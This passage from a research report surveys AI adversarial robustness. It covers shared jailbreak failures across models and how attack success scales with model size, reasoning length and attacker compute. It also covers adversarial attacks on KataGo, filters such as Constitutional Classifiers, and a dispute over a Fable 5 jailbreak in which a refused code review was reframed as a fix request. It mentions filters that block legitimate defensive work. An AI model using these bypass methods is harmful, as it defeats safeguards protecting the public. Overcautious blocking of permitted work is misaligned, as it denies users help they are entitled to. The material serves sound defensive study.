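*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares models by the style of the prompts that broke them. It sorts prompts into a 25 × 25 grid by how indirectly they make their request and how much authority they claim. A search program altered prompts, assigned each to a cell, and kept the prompt in each cell that produced the worst response. A cell counts as a failure if that response scores above 0.5 out of 1 with two judge models.

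The three main maps look very different. Llama-3-8B failed in 370 of the 394 cells that the search filled. GPT-OSS-20B failed in 146 of 227, in scattered patches. GPT-5-Mini failed in none of about 450, and its top score was exactly 0.50. That ceiling may come from the scoring rule, which seems to give half the weight to the judges' yes-or-no votes.

The researchers measured overlap on five other models (Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Maverick and three Claude models), with a smaller search of 3,000 queries each:

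| Number of models that failed in a cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 64 | 43 | 28 | 30 | 28 |

The counts in the table add up to 193 cells. Munshi and colleagues also report 296 cells in which no model failed, but that brings the total to 489 instead of 625, so at least one number is wrong. The table's counts are probably close to correct, because they imply 494 failures when each model's failures are counted separately, and the models' individual results add up to about 525.

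All five models failed together in 28 cells, whereas we would expect about 0.07 if failures fell independently across the whole grid. But much of this overlap could come from the search, which filled only 19% to 28% of the grid for each model, mostly with failures. If the five searches had all filled the same 116 cells, independent failures within those cells would have produced about 19 shared failures. The searches overlapped only partly, so we would expect fewer than 19 by chance, but the maps are still much weaker evidence of shared failures than they appear. Each cell also covers a broad style of prompt, so two models can fail in the same cell on different requests.

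The researchers also report that, for pairs of models, 48% to 69% of the cells filled for at least one model are filled for both. These cells include safe responses, so the overlap doesn't measure shared failures.

### Do accurate models make the same mistakes?

Ordinary mistakes need separate evidence, since nobody is trying to cause them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

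When two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and architectures. The measure includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all questions and subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

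similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they both choose the right answer 81% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.3% of the time, so they agree on 81.3% of questions. If they instead agree on 90%, their similarity score is 0.46. The full version of the score uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

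Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the rise isn't mainly due to all models tending to fail on hard questions.

Other studies give mixed results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of the two best models it tested, and 0.90 among a weaker group. The 0.12 figure comes from 62 tasks and a single pair of models, so it suggests that the broader trend has exceptions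 but can't overturn it.

### Shared faults and shared training

Wrong answer keys could be much of the reason that more accurate models share more mistakes. When the key is wrong, two good models both give the right answer, and the benchmark counts this as a shared mistake.

In a hypothetical four-option test, 2% of the answer keys are wrong, and two models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If each model truly errs on 30% of questions, they give the same answer on 38% of the questions that the test marks wrong for both. If each truly errs on only 5%, the figure is 87%, even though their real mistakes are no more alike. The models make fewer real mistakes, so questions with wrong keys make up most of those marked wrong for both.

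But faulty answer keys can't explain all of the agreement. For models that miss half of all ten-option questions, the same 2% fault rate would raise agreement only from 11% to about 12%, far below the 42% that Kim and colleagues found on their larger leaderboard. Tempting wrong options and shared training probably contribute more there.

Results on models that judge other models' answers are also consistent with faulty labels. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 on a benchmark for judges. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. If hard questions caused the shared errors, weaker judges should have failed on those questions too. Wrong labels, or preferences that only the leading models share, would explain the pattern better.

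The test format can also create false patterns. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and this pattern depended on one small model.

There is better evidence for shared training as a cause. In Kim and colleagues' larger data set, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. The distillation experiment showed more directly that training one model on another's answers can pass on the other's weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues' ten image classifiers shared both their data and their architecture, and pixel attacks transferred easily between them. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that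 adversarial examples exploit useful but fragile patterns in the data, models trained on the same data should learn many of the same ones. None of this evidence separates the effect of shared data from that of similar training methods.

### A second model as a safeguard

Shared failures limit how much safety a developer can gain by combining models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that if the models in a group all fail together on a fraction β of questions, no method that chooses among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. This applies to majority votes and to systems that send each question to the most suitable model.

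Correlations between pairs of models don't determine β. Chen tested 67 models on 330 difficult maths problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. Because 17 is a small number, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong reference answer would also make every model appear to fail, so these 17 problems are the ones most worth checking by hand. Even so, a developer who looked only at pairs would have overestimated the benefit of adding more models.

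Jailbreaks that transfer between models can also help the defender. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks each prompt, along with small models' draft answers to it, before the prompt reaches the main model. If a jailbreak also works on a small model, the harmful draft reveals it. Compared with a filter given only the prompt, this reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by 32% on average, although the benefit varied widely between tests.

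The small models don't need to share the main model's particular weaknesses. They can be easier to break in general, as long as they still respond differently to harmless prompts. An attack could still get through if it works on the main model but not on the small ones, or if the filter fails to recognise the harmful drafts the attack produces.

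## Do larger models and longer reasoning leave less to exploit?

Larger models and longer reasoning often make a particular attack less successful, but they don't reliably stop an attacker who can switch methods. Reasoning helps most when the rules are clear. In those cases, a model that reasons long enough can resist some attacks almost completely. For harmful requests, a developer's safety work seems to matter more than the model's size or how long it reasons.

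Discussions of this subject often merge the claim that a fixed attack succeeds less often on a larger model with the claim that the easiest successful attack takes more effort. Suppose a new model blocks every attack in a test, but a slightly different attack still works and takes no more effort. The measured attack success rate has fallen to zero, but the model is almost as easy to attack as before. Effort can also rise without changing the measured rate. A model that first fails on the tenth attempt has the same success rate within ten attempts (ASR@10) as one that fails on the first, but a successful attack takes ten times as many attempts.

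### Counting the attacker's compute

To measure scaling, researchers vary one quantity and record how attack success changes. The quantity can be the model's size, its training compute, the length of its reasoning or the attacker's compute. Researchers usually count compute in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens.

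In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used this formula to put different jailbreaks on one scale. They made up to ten attempts on each of 200 harmful requests and added up the operations used by the target, the judge and any model that helped the attacker. The table compares the 0.5 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model. It shows the average number of operations per request, in trillions, by the time the attack had succeeded on half of the requests.

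| Attack | Success on the small model | Success on the large model | Cost on the small model | Cost on the large model | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, which uses the model's internals to choose text to add | 99% | 73% | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20-fold |
| Another model rewrites the request after each refusal | 99% | 97% | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| Ready-made disguises, picked at random | 99% | 94% | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

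Gradient search needed 20 times as much compute on the larger model, but an attacker would use the disguises instead, which needed less than three times as much. Most of the 20-fold increase comes from running a larger model. Each step of the gradient search tries 128 candidates on the target, and a model with 14 times as many parameters needs about 14 times as many operations for each one. The search was also limited to ten steps, which is few for this type of attack.

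More training doesn't always help either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after successive training stages. The disguises worked on 50% of requests after training on example answers, 67% after further training on people's preferences, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

### The record on images

Image classifiers became very accurate long before they became robust. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) noted in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the best models classified nearly 100% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the best score was 71%, even with adversarial training.

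To find out whether more compute would close the gap, they trained models of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted a scaling law:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The loss combines errors on ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training set grow, but E stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model reached 74% accuracy under attack, and their law predicts that this accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

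In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack had changed about one in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. The predicted ceiling therefore seems to come largely from faulty test images, but the gap between 74% and 90% is a real weakness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, October 2025) still described the problem as unsolved, even on CIFAR-10.

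### Larger language models, with and without adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied language models over a much wider range of sizes. They mostly used classification tasks, such as spotting spam, because even tiny models can do these well and nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. The attacker used gradient search to choose ten tokens to add to each text. An attack counted only if the model had classified the original text correctly.

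Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against a Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Accuracy on unaltered emails was a poor guide to vulnerability, since even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of them correctly.

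Adversarial training worked much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level of robustness, but more compute in total.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the developer trains for longer. The relationship was roughly

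attacker's compute ∝ (training compute)^s

with s below 1 at every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, the developer would have to quadruple the adversarial training to make the attacker double their compute. In that sense, attackers gain more from each extra unit of compute. But the formula compares growth rates, not total bills. The developer pays for training once, while the attacker in these experiments had to search again for every text.

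The advantage also shifted towards the defender as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues, attacking sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute than defending them. That projection assumes the attacker keeps using a similar method. Models trained to resist attack text at the end of the input did not reliably resist the same kind of text at the beginning, whatever their size.

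### Reasoning for longer under attack

Developers can also use compute for defence by letting reasoning models think for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which are now old, without training the models against the attacks.

In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker wrote that passage to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. When the attacker filled it with examples of the wrong behaviour, longer examples worked better. But for any fixed length, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also reduced the success rate to zero in most tests where the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

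For harmful requests, however, an adaptive attacker, itself a language model, needed only a few attempts to succeed at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguity about what the rules allow than to weak defences. The attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked a general question, so an informative answer might follow the rules and still serve the original purpose. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies a limit to the method, because longer reasoning can't enforce a rule that doesn't clearly cover the request.

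They also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview without knowing how long it was reasoning:

| | Shortest reasoning | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The longest reasoning roughly doubled the work of finding a jailbreak, a much smaller benefit than in the maths tests. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks, so the differences between the middle reasoning levels mean little.

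*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the reasoning limit raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from 35%, and protected a secret key in about 80% of cases, up from 60%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

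The benefit of longer reasoning can reverse if the attacker can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever forbidden text appeared there, whatever the final answer was. Longer reasoning gives that text more chances to appear. By this measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer. This is a serious problem if the attacker wants a secret, but it matters less if they want the model to do something, because a model can mention an injected instruction in its reasoning without following it.

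Longer reasoning also did little against altered images. McDonald and colleagues report that a version of o1 that reads images misclassified 46% of attacked images, and 39% with the longest reasoning. They argue that reasoning helps only if the model perceives the attacked input well enough to apply its instructions. In one test, they told models to ignore text in a picture while a gradient attack tried to make them repeat it. The instruction made the attack much harder on a model with extensive adversarial training, but an ordinary model still failed within 300 steps.

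Some studies find that reasoning makes models less safe. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised its share of harmful answers from 30.9% to 41.5%, with smaller increases in two smaller versions. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) cites opposite results for DeepSeek-R1, where attacks succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 39% for its non-reasoning counterpart. The paper suggests that studies reporting harm often use attacks aimed at the reasoning. Turning reasoning on also differs from lengthening it, so these results don't necessarily contradict those of Wu and colleagues.

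### The gap between attacker and target

A more capable model may resist attacks better, but it also makes a better attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied both effects in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were open models that the researchers had modified to stop refusing requests. Each attacker used four kinds of jailbreak on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts each, and the researchers kept the best result for each pair.

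They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and converted scores and success rates with the function logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Their typical curve is:

- gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)
- logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The strongest attacker scored about 62%, and Panfilov and colleagues assume 89.8% for a human expert. Their formula then gives these success rates:

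| Target's score | Attacker scoring 62% | Human, assumed to score 89.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 31% | 89% |
| 85% | 5% | 49% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% |

They predict that human attackers will become much less effective as models overtake them. The trend fits most of their data well, but the forecast for people is weak because a multiple-choice score is a crude measure of jailbreaking skill, and people can learn and reuse new methods. Near the top of the scale, a few errors in the answer key could also change the calculated gap considerably.

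Safety training can also outweigh capability. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted, but later Llama models lost that advantage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found almost no relationship between capability and robustness in data from human attackers, with capability explaining only about 10% of the variation. Dziemian and colleagues concluded from their prompt-injection contest that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Panfilov and colleagues included many weak models, which probably made the effect of capability easier to see.

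### When the attackers improve too

The clearest recent evidence comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind used successive Gemini models as both attackers and targets in 100 prompt-injection scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker tried to make the target take a harmless, unrelated action, such as recording made-up health readings while booking a tutor. Sixteen copies of the attacker worked in parallel and shared notes. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they succeeded, within 150 queries unless noted otherwise.

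| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Target's own model attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking | Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 13% | 34% |

Argon is still much more robust than the earlier models when it attacks itself, but the improvement is smaller than it looks in a test with only the oldest attacker, where Argon would seem to have solved the problem. The experiment can't separate the effects of size from those of Google's safety training. Capability alone was clearly not enough to make models robust, because Argon broke the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 95% to 99% of scenarios within 150 queries.

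Argon's success rate against itself rose from 13% to 34% when the limit increased from 150 queries to 320. If each query had a fixed, independent chance of success, we would expect at most about 26%. The agents therefore seem to have learned during the search, although 100 scenarios is a small sample. They could also learn from one scenario to the next. When Argon could save and reuse successful strategies, its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries rose from about 65% to 95%.

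Newer models aren't always harder to attack. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that an automated attack on four successive generations of Google's open Gemma models had average success rates of 21%, 19%, 34% and 12%. The differences are consistent but, with only three runs per model, not statistically significant. Franco also found that Fable 5.1 lost most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under the same types of attack.

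Successful attacks can nevertheless quickly come to take much longer when a developer strengthens its defences. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first, but more than 7 hours to develop a new one for the second. The institute attributes such progress to extra safety training, monitoring and faster fixes, and found much less progress outside biology. It had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

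## Does fixing the failures that are found remove the ones that are not?

Fixing a known failure usually removes it and some similar ones, but rarely the rest. The clearest exceptions are repairs that make a whole type of failure impossible, such as a fixed rule that forbids a certain move. Repairs that a model learns from examples tend to make the next failure harder to find without eliminating it.

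### Few large regions or many small ones

A developer can repair a failure by adding it to the training data (adversarial training), by adding a filter or by writing a fixed rule. How far this gets depends on how the failures are grouped. Suppose a model always fails on 0.1% of inputs, like Model B, and each repair fixes one whole region of similar failures. If all the regions are the same size, the error rate falls like this:

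| Repairs made | Error rate if there are 10 regions | Error rate if there are 10,000 regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.09995% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0999% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.09% |

A developer can fix every failure with ten repairs if there are only ten regions, but if there are 10,000, a thousand repairs only raise the number of random tries an attacker needs to find the next failure from 1,000 to about 1,111.

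Retesting the old failures can't distinguish these cases, because every repaired input passes in both. The effort needed to find a new failure is more informative, since it should rise steeply after repairs if there are only a few regions of failures. In practice, a repair may also fix only part of a region or cause new failures elsewhere.

### Can a catalogue of failures be complete?

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the answer depends on how a model is used. In open-ended use, new kinds of failure can keep appearing, so no finite list of repairs covers them all. In a bounded use, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction, the same kinds recur and a developer can repair most of them. They count a use as bounded only if its inputs, users, data formats, knowledge sources, policies, task length and standard for a good answer all stay fixed for a set period.

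The result for open-ended use follows almost directly from its assumption that there is an endless series of failures, where any finite set of repairs that covers the earlier failures misses the next one. The result also concerns the worst case, so the uncovered failures could be so rare that they hardly affect the average. That rarity wouldn't protect against someone who is looking for them.

The argument for bounded use has three steps:

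1. After T observed failures, the number of distinct kinds found is at most A + σ ln T, where A and σ are constants for that use. The number stops growing at C, the total number of kinds.
2. Repairing the m most common kinds removes about ln m ÷ ln C of the failures.
3. To cut the error rate on difficult decisions from e to ε, a developer therefore needs about C^(1 − ε/e) repairs, rounded up.

With C = 17, the number of categories in ErrorAtlas, the formula gives 5 repairs to halve the error rate, 13 to cut it tenfold, and all 17 to cut it a hundredfold. A short list of repairs can therefore make a poor model decent, but making it extremely reliable requires the complete list. The last categories are also the hardest to find. With σ = 1.85, the value that Arbuzov and colleagues suggest for planning, finding five more categories could take 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten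 more could take 220 times as many.

The weakest assumption is in the first step, that the number of distinct kinds of failure grows with the logarithm of the number of failures. It rests on three error taxonomies with roughly 8 to 20 categories each. Researchers chose how finely to divide them, so the lists may be short only because people prefer short lists. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has published the data that would settle this, a count of distinct kinds as failures accumulate within one use. The number of different words in a text grows much faster than a logarithm, roughly as a power of the text's length. If failures behaved like words, with an exponent of 0.5, collecting 100 times as many would reveal ten times as many kinds. Under the logarithmic rule, it would add only eight or nine kinds.

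The formula also assumes that each repair removes its kind of failure completely. Some repairs do, such as software that prevents every formatting error by letting a model choose only tokens that fit the required format. Others are only partial. Running a program and showing the model the error messages helps with faulty syntax but not with faulty logic.

The definition of a bounded use also excludes most attackers, because it fixes the inputs in advance. Someone who hides instructions in a contract changes what the contract-review system reads. The argument is therefore more convincing for ordinary mistakes than for deliberate attacks.

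### A superhuman program that loses to a weak player

The board game Go is about as bounded as an AI application can be, with fixed rules, a limited set of moves each turn, and a clear result for every game. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when researchers began attacking it, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. The more possible continuations it examines before a move, counted in "visits", the more strongly it plays. Recent versions need only a few dozen visits to be superhuman.

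In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but not the network's weights. The first version won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too early. Training this attacker took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo.

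The researchers then added a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. But when they trained a new attacker against the repaired program, it exploited a completely different weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

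The ring attack won 95.7% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits. Against the original program, it still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a search that would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it wins by exploiting KataGo rather than by playing well. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

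People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses. As with the bank cards described at the start of this report, years of ordinary use had not revealed a failure that an opponent could learn to trigger almost at will.

### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a variation on the same attack.

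Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of that repair, along with two other repairs. One alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, in case the weakness came from how the original network processes the board. The table also includes a result for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, from FAR.AI's summary *Beyond the Board*.

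| Repair | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2023 | Adapted ring attack | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| More of the same training, to December 2023 | Another ring attack | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 |
| Positions from those two attacks added, to May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 56% at 65,536 |
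| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Attacker from the last round | 42% at 65,536 |
| | Ring attack trained separately | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| New type of network | Adapted ring attack | 78% at 65,536 |

The gift attack was a new kind of failure. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table use rings, but they differ in, for example, the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person sees little difference between these variations and can defend against all of them in much the same way, but KataGo apparently has to learn many of them separately.

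So what people describe as one kind of failure is many separate failures in the program. This means that a catalogue can describe a failure correctly without showing how to repair it fully. "Ring attack" was a correct entry from 2022, but nobody had found a repair that worked against every version of the attack. The rule about passing worked better because it is possible to state exactly when a pass is safe. A similar rule would be much harder to write for capturing stones, which is a large part of the game.

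The repairs did make some attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained ring attack's win rate stalled at 4% against the defended program at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original attack against the unrepaired program. But the new attack still won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the compute that went into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took relatively little compute. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, so faster ways to find varied attacks might eventually let the repairs catch up with new attacks.

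They suspect that self-play is part of the problem, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. KataGo's website reported in September 2026 that its training was running well with new transformer models. The network that Tseng and colleagues tested was also a transformer, though of a different design, so changing the type of network may not be enough.

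### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried something similar with text. It wanted a filter that would almost never pass a story continuation in which somebody gets hurt. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes how contractors searched for injuries that the filter missed, sometimes with a tool that suggested changes to the text. The researchers then trained the filter on those examples.

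After this training, the average time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool, and from 13 minutes to 26 with it. The error rate on ordinary text did not improve. Redwood later wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal, because failures still appeared in random samples and some were blatant.

Doubling the time needed to find a failure is a real gain, but it is much less than one would expect if the contractors had been working through a short list of regions where the filter fails. Redwood cautioned that poor choices in its training process could also explain the result. The experiment is useful mainly because it measured both ordinary errors and search time. A developer would have concluded from ordinary errors alone that the training did nothing, and might have thought from search time alone that the filter was becoming reliable.

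### Filters for a whole subject

For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic writes rules for which content is allowed and which is forbidden, instead of collecting failures one at a time. A language model turns these rules into a large set of artificial examples in many styles and languages. Anthropic then trains filters on these examples to check both the user's messages and the model's answers. If this works, one repair covers a whole subject, including attacks that nobody has tried.

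Sharma, Tong and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that the filters reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The filters needed about 24% more compute. Anthropic's 2026 successor system brought the extra compute down to about 1%. People have attacked three versions of the system:

| | Prototype | Version in the 2025 public test | 2026 successor |
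|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of human attacks | over 3,000 | about 3,700 | about 1,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect on ordinary requests | refused too many to be practical | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | refused 0.05% |

The drop in refusals between the last two versions is impressive, but the hours of testing don't show that the newest version is harder to break. Attackers found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of the public test and none in 1,700 hours of testing the newest version. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, 1,700 hours without one would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 570 hours or so. The tests also differed in participants, tasks and rules, and attackers found one serious vulnerability in the newest version that fell short of a universal jailbreak.

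Measuring an attack's difficulty in human hours can also greatly overstate it. The filters made attacks much harder for people working by hand, but the UK AI Security Institute's automated search still got past them.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as a failure, let alone whether a repair worked. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. At the same time, it released Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

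Fable 5's cybersecurity filters had an unusually wide "safety margin". They were designed to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attack that got slightly past them would get only low-risk help. This is another way to deal with failures that nobody has found yet, but it also meant refusing more legitimate work.

On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model because of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak report mentioned earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

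Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, read the research at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code, and that the researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes. She argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need to find, fix and test flaws every day.

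The government disagreed. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the presidential adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic told officials other available models could easily do the same, but the officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. The privacy association IAPP reports that a senior White House official called the controls a last resort. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift them.

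Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code for exploiting one of them. This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But it comes from the company with the most to lose, and it doesn't show what else the technique might have produced with more work. The government's case is harder to assess because its letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the concern.

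### What the repair changed

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as AI Safety Newsletter reports.

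The 99% figure applies to one known technique, as did KataGo's perfect record against the original ring attacker after its first repair. It doesn't measure how well the filter would block someone who adapts the technique. Even for the known version, a 1% chance of getting through on each independent attempt would mean a 50% chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and if so, retrying would gain little.

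The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and the extra false alarms are consistent with that. Useful and harmful requests overlap so much here that a filter can't remove the harmful ones without also removing some useful ones.

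Anthropic has since loosened another filter. In an announcement about Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic says it rewrote the filter's rules and retrained the filter to allow more harmless research, after checking that it would still generally block harmful content. Each such change affects which requests are blocked, so attack tests run before the change may no longer describe the system.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The current proposal has four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain it. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would score low on the first two. The scale could clarify such disputes, but it only rates jailbreaks that somebody has already found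 and doesn't estimate how many remain.

### A new version that was better and worse

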